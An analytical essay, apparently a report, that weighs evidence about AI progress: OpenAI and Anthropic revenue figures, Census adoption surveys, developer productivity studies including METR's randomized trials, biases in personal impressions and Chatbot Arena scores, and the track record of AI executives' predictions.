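Leaked figures can be badly wrong. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. That would mean about $5.8 billion in September, leaving only $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August together. Monthly revenue would have been slightly below the second quarter's average in July and August, then almost tripled in September. OpenAI itself told investors in September that the annual figure was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report.

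The run rate was still about $50 billion two months later, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A reviewer could have reported accelerating growth at OpenAI when writing in mid-November and stalled growth when writing in December. Neither report would necessarily reflect how much people used the models, because revenue also depends on price. A customer who moved from Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of the price, would have to use five times as many tokens to spend the same amount.

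Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Revenue rose by about $6.8 billion and then by $5.4 billion. Its lead over OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

The number of ChatGPT users is a weaker measure of value. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the latest figure for paying customers, about 100 million, or 8.5% of weekly users. More than nine users in ten pay nothing, and someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. The count also has a ceiling, much like a benchmark. Growth slowed from 500 million users in the ten months to October 2025 to roughly 400 million in the next thirteen, but any product that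 already reaches a billion people will struggle to keep growing at its old rate.

Profit figures can mislead in both directions. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the headline number in Anthropic's filing was a net loss of $80.7 billion in six months. But $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026). Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million, or 4% of revenue, compared with 184% a year earlier. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, more than it took in.

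Revenue rose with test scores, but not in proportion. The ECI record rose by 12 points in 2025, while Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold and OpenAI's run rate slightly more than tripled. The two companies' best models had similar scores, so the scores can't explain why one grew so much faster. Anthropic started from a much smaller base and had a popular coding tool.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The share saying yes rose steadily from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, when three-quarters of firms still said they weren't using AI or didn't know.

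*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes two changes to the bureau's question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked firms about using AI in "producing goods or services", and between 7% and 13% said yes, depending on their size. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share saying yes jumped. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share dipped to 24.2% in the next survey and reached 25.0% in the one ending on 1 November. Some larger dips occurred without any change of wording, so the new name may have made little difference.

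Other surveys produce much higher figures because they count different things:

- Large firms use AI more. Willison's average for firms with at least 250 employees was about 41% in October. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weighted firms by their number of employees, the share rose from 18% to 32%.
- Employees may use AI when the firm doesn't report it. In November 2025 about 41% of individuals in a national survey used generative AI for work, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.
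- Payment records cover only a particular company's customers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI at more than half by September 2026, but the data come from Ramp, a corporate card company.

Firms have become good at predicting their own adoption of AI. TechInformed (2026) reports on a government working paper that compared firms' expectations with what happened six months later. In late 2025, slightly more than 20% of firms expected to be using AI by the following spring, and slightly more than 21% were. AI companies' revenue in 2025, by contrast, far exceeded forecasters' expectations.

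### What firms got for it

McKinsey's 2026 survey found that 44% of respondents' organisations were scaling AI across the business, up from 38% a year earlier, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026). But only 37% reported any positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes, the same share as in 2025. This is disappointing, though the share doesn't measure the size of the effect. A company whose earnings rose 1% from AI in 2025 and 10% in 2026 would be counted the same way in both years.

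PwC got a similar answer from chief executives in the survey it published in January 2026. Of 4,454 respondents, 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% had seen both.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms were using AI, but about nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. One reason may be that people use AI so little. The executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week. If AI let an executive do three hours' work in that time, she would save 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

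Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had taken part in its training programme, 93% of AI users reported a positive impact, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). An owner who writes her advertisements faster can truthfully report both a positive impact on her business and no measurable change in its productivity.

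### More code, but not much more software

Software is the best field for studying the steps between faster work and better business results, because developers leave a record of each one. They write lines of code, save related changes together as a "commit", and propose adding the changes to the project in a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews. Eventually they publish a release that people can use.

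Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that fewer people in the comparison group would be using AI undetected. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is the sum of the effects of the three kinds of tool.

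| Stage | Autocomplete | Agent working with the developer | Agent working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 72% | About 150% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | About 30% |

In this study, commits rose by about 145% when agents that work alone are excluded, nearly five times the 30% rise in releases. The usual summary compares the rise in releases with a 180% rise in coding activity, which slightly exaggerates the contrast because the 180% includes those agents. The releases figure leaves them out because they can't publish a release themselves.

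Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which every stage needs both the material from the stage before and human effort. Suppose that material rises to y times its old level while human effort stays the same. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, output at the next stage rises to

(0.75y⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times its old level. Doubling the incoming material raises output by 43%. An unlimited supply raises it by only 59%, because people still have to do their part. After five such stages, even infinite code would increase releases by about 9%.

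The 10% increase in releases measured for autocomplete is already at that limit. By this model, agents could add another 20% only by helping with the later stages as well. The model is highly simplified, as its creators acknowledge, but it shows why tools that write code better may not produce much more software. Results also varied by tool, with releases rising by 29% among users of Claude Code and hardly at all among users of the agents from GitHub and OpenAI.

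Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. They found more new apps in most of them since mid-2025, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of the new apps attracted almost no audience. The study doesn't show whether those apps are poor or people need more time to find them, and it doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves.

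### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 months at one such company. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study's estimates use the 564 of 802 developers who had at least three active months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

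AI may not have caused all of this. When He and colleagues compared developers who started using AI with coworkers in the same month whose use hadn't changed, they estimated an increase of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave roughly 14% and 18%, and the higher estimate could have been due to chance. Both methods probably understate a benefit that grows over time, though. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper limit than an average.

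The typical pull request became larger, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours accounted for at most about a fifth of the gain. Code review came under the most strain. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company kept up by letting AI do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

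Engineers did not undo changes more often afterwards, but code that is hard to maintain can take years to cause trouble, so any harm may not have appeared yet. AI increased pull requests more in newer projects, by 44% in those started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

The two studies agree more closely than their headline numbers suggest. Demirer and colleagues also found that pull requests more than doubled, and He and colleagues did not measure releases, sales or what the new code achieved. The share of code that AI writes is an even less informative measure. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) that AI wrote 29% of American programmers' new Python functions but had raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

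### Late, small or unmeasured?

One explanation for the gap is that the benefits take time. Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology seems to lower productivity before raising it. For example, a firm with 100 workers might make 100 units a year. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI, output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%. The firm has gained a better way of working, but the statistics show only the lost output. The next year, all 100 work in production and make 115 units.

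The results of He and colleagues fit this pattern fairly well. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and doubled after about nine months. The developers may have learned to use AI better, or the models may have improved. Demirer and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Claude Code's effect on its earliest users rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes, because a made-up release date in August 2025 showed as large an effect as the real ones.

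A second possibility is that the gains are small and will stay small, because a lack of code, reports and emails never held most businesses back. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, which would be worthwhile but much less than one would expect from test scores alone.

The third explanation is that AI helps in ways the figures don't capture. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, but they add little to measured output because most of them pay nothing. The figures can also miss savings. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI. The seller loses revenue, although the customer still gets the software. But unmeasured benefits don't explain McKinsey's flat 37% well, because lower costs should raise a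 company's own profits unless competition forces it to cut prices.

Fast-growing AI revenue is compatible with all three explanations because it is still tiny relative to the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic had about $27 billion in combined revenue in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate, which is roughly 0.1% of world output. If customers gained three dollars for every dollar they spent, the gain would be about 0.3% of world output, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in growth. Customers do seem to benefit, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use and could use less.

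The explanations differ in what they predict for 2027:

| If the gains are | Reported effects on earnings | Software | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Rise first at firms that adopted early | Releases start to catch up with commits, and new apps find users | Keeps growing |
| Small | Stay near 37% of firms | More code, but little more use of new apps | Slows as firms drop tools that don't pay |
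| Unmeasured | Stay flat or rise slowly | More software that firms build for themselves | Keeps growing despite weak official figures |

Adoption won't help to choose between the three explanations. At the past year's pace, the Census figure would reach about 35% by the end of 2027, which is consistent with all of them. OpenAI's flat autumn results are also ambiguous because the company cut its prices.

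So far the evidence for a delay is strongest in software. For most other firms, the simplest explanation is that the gains are small. The J-curve can be used to excuse any disappointing year, so it needs a deadline. The developers in He and colleagues' study took about nine months to double their output, and the organisations that were already scaling AI in McKinsey's 2025 survey will have had two years by the summer of 2027. If they still report no more effect on earnings than they did at the start, it will be hard to keep blaming a delay.

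## How accurate are people's impressions of what AI does for them?

Employees may say that AI saves them hours every week while their firm's executives see no effect on productivity. Both could be right, because time saved on one task can be wasted on another. But the employees could also be wrong about the hours. A worker does each task only once, so if she used AI, she can only estimate how long the task would have taken without it.

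### A trial in which programmers misjudged their own speed

METR dealt with this problem by randomly choosing when people could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

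Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

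Earlier studies often counted lines of code or pull requests, which can increase because AI writes longer code or because developers split their work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so neither effect could make them look more productive.

The table compares the measured effect with what people expected and what the developers believed afterwards. The last column applies each figure to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

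| | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

By the end, the average developer had done eight or nine tasks with AI allowed, and the group still believed that AI had made them faster. The confidence interval for the measured slowdown is 2% to 39%. The simple averages differ by 34%, which is more than the adjusted estimate. Becker and colleagues made the adjustment because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions.

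The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would make the tasks take more or less time.

The slowdown itself may not apply to many other people. These developers knew their code very well, and they slowed down more on the tasks they were most familiar with. They also knew unwritten rules about their projects that the AI tools didn't use. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups in small new projects or unfamiliar code. The study was also small, with sixteen developers who reported their own working times, although the researchers could compare many of these with screen recordings. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, but those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount.

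METR considers the developers' misjudgment a more reliable finding than the slowdown. The bottom of the confidence interval is close to zero, so the true slowdown could have been tiny, but the 20% speedup the developers estimated is 22 points outside the interval. METR considered playing down the slowdown when it published the trial because it expected people to conclude that AI tools were useless. It led with the slowdown anyway because that was what it had measured.

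### Why didn't the developers notice?

Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain this. The screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output, and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort. If people judge time partly by effort, an easy two hours may feel shorter than a hard hour and a half. However, the researchers found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

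People may also judge a tool by how often it gives them something they can use. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites research by Ziegler and colleagues on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Users' sense of being productive was most closely related to how often they accepted its suggestions. But accepting a suggestion saves time only if finding and fixing it takes less time than writing the code yourself. In METR's trial, the developers accepted fewer than 44% of suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the AI's code.

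People can also underestimate the benefit. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot were 56% faster but guessed they had gained only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Such web servers are probably common in training data, so the task may have suited AI unusually well. It would therefore be a mistake to lower every personal estimate by the 39 points that separated belief from measurement in METR's trial.

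Someone can also be right about how AI affects her own work but wrong about how it affects her team's, because she doesn't see the extra time colleagues spend checking her code. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering work. Individual developers were producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

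### The repeat trial that METR stopped trusting

METR began another trial in August 2025, as many developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why METR didn't believe them.

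| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time, though METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 82 minutes with it for the returning developers and 96 for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, so even taken at face value, the later results don't establish that AI made either group faster.

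Selection was the bigger problem. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the trial was missing some of the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

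Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it reduces ten hours of work to eight. If she keeps those four tasks out of a trial, the researchers will find that AI saves her no time.

Other problems made the times hard to interpret. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long either task had taken. One finished none of the tasks that had been assigned by coin toss to be done without AI. Others produced work of a different quality with AI, so the two sets of tasks were no longer equivalent.

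METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Its view rests largely on conversations with participants, even though participants in an earlier trial misjudged their own speed. Their refusal to work without AI is better evidence than their estimates, because they gave up paid work. But it shows only that they valued AI, perhaps because it made work more pleasant. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* overstates the early findings by describing them as a significant gain in productivity.

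### Doing things faster and doing more valuable things

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, doctoral students and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

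A speedup from AI can overstate the gain in value because people choose different tasks when AI makes them faster to do. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose she spends four hours of a 40-hour week on the website and the other 36 on her usual work at her usual speed. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours and the whole week's work 156, so she is 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent 120 hours on the website. If it is worth about as much to her as six hours of her usual work, her week is worth 42 hours of usual work instead of 40, a gain of 5%.

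Speed gains can understate AI's value, since AI may let someone do a valuable task that she couldn't have done without it. But METR expects speed gains to overstate value more often.

One of the questions about value also asked respondents to look back and ahead, and the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The first figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's original trial believed they were getting at the time, when they were actually working more slowly. The respondents were different people with different jobs, so they may have been right, but their memory of a gain that spring doesn't confirm that there was one.

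METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or too cautious. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the three questions about value. It could examine published work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

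The sample in METR's survey wasn't representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong opinions about AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which is consistent with a large gain in value. But nobody had to pay, and METR used Claude to estimate the salaries.

### A trial in which everyone uses AI

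If developers won't work without AI, researchers can still compare one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months apart. Each had eight hours to make the same program run faster, one that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

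This design prevents participants from holding back the tasks that suit AI best, and it measures the improvement from one model to another more directly than a comparison with people working without AI. But it covers only one task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure, so an agent can try many changes and keep whatever works. It also can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

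### What sways people's opinions of a model

People also judge whether a new model is better than the old one. This doesn't require them to imagine working without AI, but other things can mislead them.

A model's tone affects how clever it seems. Leech thought GPT-4o's style and flattery helped it stay popular after GPT-5 was released. A confident, well-organised answer can also hide a mistake from someone who doesn't know the subject, while a cold or cluttered style can make a model seem worse than it is even when its answer is correct.

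Memorable failures can outweigh a long run of ordinary successes in people's impressions of AI. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Suppose someone makes 20 requests a day and a new model cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5%. She will see an average of one failure a day instead of two, but failures that didn't happen are hard to remember, and one absurd answer may be all she tells her friends about.

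People also get used to a model and start asking more of it. If a user moves on to harder tasks whenever the model improves, it may keep failing three times in ten for years while its abilities grow enormously. Habit can also make AI seem more valuable. A developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. He could be right about the time AI saves, but being used to it can also make working without it feel slower.

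Practice makes it hard to tell whether the model or the user has improved. A new model may seem disappointing in its first week because the user's instructions suit the old one, and later gains may come from better instructions. METR found no clear sign of learning during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so practice doesn't always help quickly. But when developers' output kept rising for months, He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models.

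Many people judge AI by an old or cheap model, or use a strong one only for easy tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Claude Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that he uses it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who only wants help with emails could therefore try the model with the highest ECI score and truthfully report no improvement.

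### How Arena turns opinions into scores

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, is designed to remove some of these biases. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Hiding the names stops people from favouring a model because its maker is famous, and the site collects a very large number of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests.

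Arena doesn't rank models by the share of contests they win, because a model could then do well by facing weak opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry method, which finds the scores that best account for all the results together. On Arena's scale, if model A has a score d points higher than model B, the chance that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of contests, but one with a 20-point lead wins only 53%. So a new model can take first place with a lead too small for a single user to notice.

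Arena's organisers found that voters favoured long and heavily formatted answers, and in August 2024 they introduced a correction. It adds terms to the scoring formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Suppose model A's answers are twice as long as model B's, and A wins 60% of the time. If answers twice as long usually win 60% of contests between otherwise equal models, the correction gives A and B the same score. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, and then the correction removes some of the credit they deserve. It doesn't adjust for flattery or false confidence, which are much harder to count.

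Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher by luck. If each score had a typical error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one also brings an improvement, but its score will still tend to be too high.

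The companies could also learn from the votes. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models whose developers share their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) together received less than 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena-like questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model trained this way may get better at pleasing Arena's visitors without getting better at much else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may become fitted to the format and subjects popular on Arena.

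Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that Arena showed its model to visitors too rarely. Arena's organisers disputed some of the findings and said that a company isn't treated unfairly just because a rival chooses to submit more models. That may answer the charge of favouritism, but the best of 27 scores is still a biased measure.

Arena remains good evidence of which answers people prefer at first sight. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would still prefer those answers after relying on them for a week, and Arena visitors usually have no reason to find out.

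### When the complaints were right

Users often claim that a company has secretly made a model worse. Many of these complaints could come from people getting used to the model or from a run of bad luck, but Claude users who noticed a decline in late summer 2025 were right. That September, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which confirmed that three separate faults had lowered the quality of some answers in August and early September.

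One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected less than 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a terrible week while others noticed nothing, and both groups described the service accurately. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

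Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company denied that it ever reduces quality because of high demand. Outsiders can't easily check that, and this case doesn't show how often such complaints are justified. But it shows that a model may perform differently for users than it did when its published test scores were measured.

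### What ten tries can show

Suppose someone gives an old model and a new model ten tasks each, and the old one completes six while the new one completes eight. This result doesn't clearly show progress, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap, at about 26% to 88% for the old model and 44% to 97% for the new one. The old model's interval starts at 26% because a model with that true success rate has only a 2.5% chance of completing six or more tasks out of ten. It ends at 88% because a model with that rate has only a 2.5% chance of completing six or fewer. Any success rate between those two is reasonably consistent with the old model's result.

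The intervals overlap so much that the new model could easily be worse. If two models both succeed 70% of the time and a user tries each on ten tasks, their success counts will differ by two or more in about 46% of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%, a user would need roughly 80 tasks for each model.

Journalists' tests can also be too small to show which model is better. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, VentureBeat planted five bugs in a real software project and gave each model three attempts at every bug. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in nine. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are about 38% to 88% and 32% to 84%, and even these are too narrow because repeated attempts at the same bug provide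 less information than attempts at different bugs. Opus also succeeded in 10 attempts when VentureBeat allowed it more steps per attempt. The difference in cost was much clearer, at about $89 for Fable and $29 for Opus in the original test.

Giving both models the same tasks makes a small test more informative. Suppose two models try the same 20 tasks and get the same result on 14. If the new model succeeds on the other six and the old one fails, luck is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good models would split six such tasks this unevenly only about 3% of the time. A four-to-two split would be almost no evidence that the new model is better.

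### Building a better personal test

The security start-up that saw little improvement in early 2025 was right to build its own test. An individual can do something similar in an afternoon or two, and most of the precautions are ways to avoid the mistakes described above.

She should start with 20 to 30 tasks from her recent work and save the exact instructions and files, so that every model gets the same ones. The list should include ordinary tasks, tasks AI failed at and tasks she wouldn't normally give it. If she picks only tasks she already delegates, she will introduce a different form of the selection problem in METR's second trial. She should also keep the tasks off the internet, where they could end up in training data.

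Before running anything, she should write down what counts as success. "Good enough to send after ten minutes of corrections" is a better rule than "impressive" because she can apply it the same way next year. A very demanding rule can hide progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for an employee. That result is useful to an employer, but it doesn't show which model came closest. Recording how many minutes of correction each answer needs would show that.

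A colleague or a simple script should then remove the models' names and shuffle the answers before she grades them. She may still recognise a model by its style, but it will be harder to give a favourite the benefit of the doubt. She should keep every failure in the results, including attempts that crashed or that she abandoned. She can leave out a task because its instructions were unclear, but only if she leaves it out for every model.

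Someone comparing an old model with a new one should run both on the same day instead of relying on last year's score for the old one, because their grading may have become stricter and the company may have changed the old model. They should record each model's version, reasoning effort and available tools. Running a few tasks several times will show whether a model succeeds reliably or was lucky once.

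A test like this measures the quality of the answers but not the time they save. To measure time saved, she could copy METR's method by writing down each new task, tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recording the total time, including checking. But task times vary so much that METR's interval was 37 points wide even with 246 tasks. With 20 tasks it would be roughly three and a half times as wide, so a single person could detect only a very large effect. It might still be worth doing for a month, if only to find out how far her guesses are from the recorded times.

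### When to trust experience over a benchmark

A user's own results deserve more weight than a public benchmark when she is choosing which AI model to use for her work, especially if that work differs from what the benchmark covers. A lawyer who has graded 30 contracts without knowing which model drafted them has better evidence for her purposes than any mathematics score. She can act on her results without explaining why they differ from the benchmark scores.

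Her judgment is also valuable when an expert can easily recognise quality but a program can't easily check it. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. For the same reason, many independent complaints about a sudden fault should be treated as some evidence even when the scores haven't changed, as with Claude in 2025.

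Personal experience deserves less weight when someone estimates time saved without measuring it, has tried a model only a few times, or had a favourite model and knew which one they were using. It is also a poor guide to whether AI in general improved over a year. The lawyer's results on 30 contracts measure progress only in her kind of work, just as a programming benchmark measures it only in programming. If her results disagree with the public scores, she can be confident about which model to use for her contracts, but her results don't show that reported progress in other fields is false.

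## How much weight should claims by experts and AI companies carry?

A user's own tests tell her only about her own work. For a wider view she has to rely partly on people who see more of the field, and the best informed of them usually work for AI companies or have built a reputation on one side of the argument. Four questions help to decide how far to believe them:

- Could events prove the claim wrong by a particular date?
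- What does the speaker gain if people believe it?
- What has the speaker seen that outsiders haven't?
- How did the speaker's earlier claims turn out?

A claim can be true even if the speaker has a motive to make it, but the motive makes it weaker evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that progress has sped up, and an executive would announce a speed-up 95% of the time if it had happened and 80% of the time if it hadn't. The announcement should raise your estimate only to 54%. An admission against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence. If an executive would admit to a slowdown 40% of the time when there was one and 5% of the time when there wasn't, an admission should raise your estimate of a slowdown from 50% to 89%.

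### Three predictions by people who build AI

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and see them "materially change the output of companies". The prediction has a date, but "may" means it can never be strictly wrong, and he didn't say how large a material change would be. His company, OpenAI, stood to gain because it was about to sell agents. He had probably seen agents that nobody outside OpenAI had, but from them he could learn only how agents performed in tests, not how much other companies would benefit from using them. A year later, Newport argued in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that the prediction had failed. He pointed out that OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had been more specific, describing ChatGPT filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

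On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) left out the "may" and had him predicting that AI would be writing all code within a year.

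The six months Amodei gave for AI to be writing 90% of code ran out in September 2025. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code, and 90% only on a minority of teams. Counting single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%, but few people would take the prediction to include them. If Amodei meant all professional programmers, not just Anthropic's, his prediction was off by much more.

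In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, put the share of Anthropic's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged in May. The official figure for May was lower than Cherny's informal one for January, perhaps because he was rounding up or counting different code. If "over 80%" means less than 90%, Anthropic still hadn't reached Amodei's 90% threshold 14 months after he predicted it. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so someone who tripled Amodei's timeline would have done better than someone who ignored the forecast.

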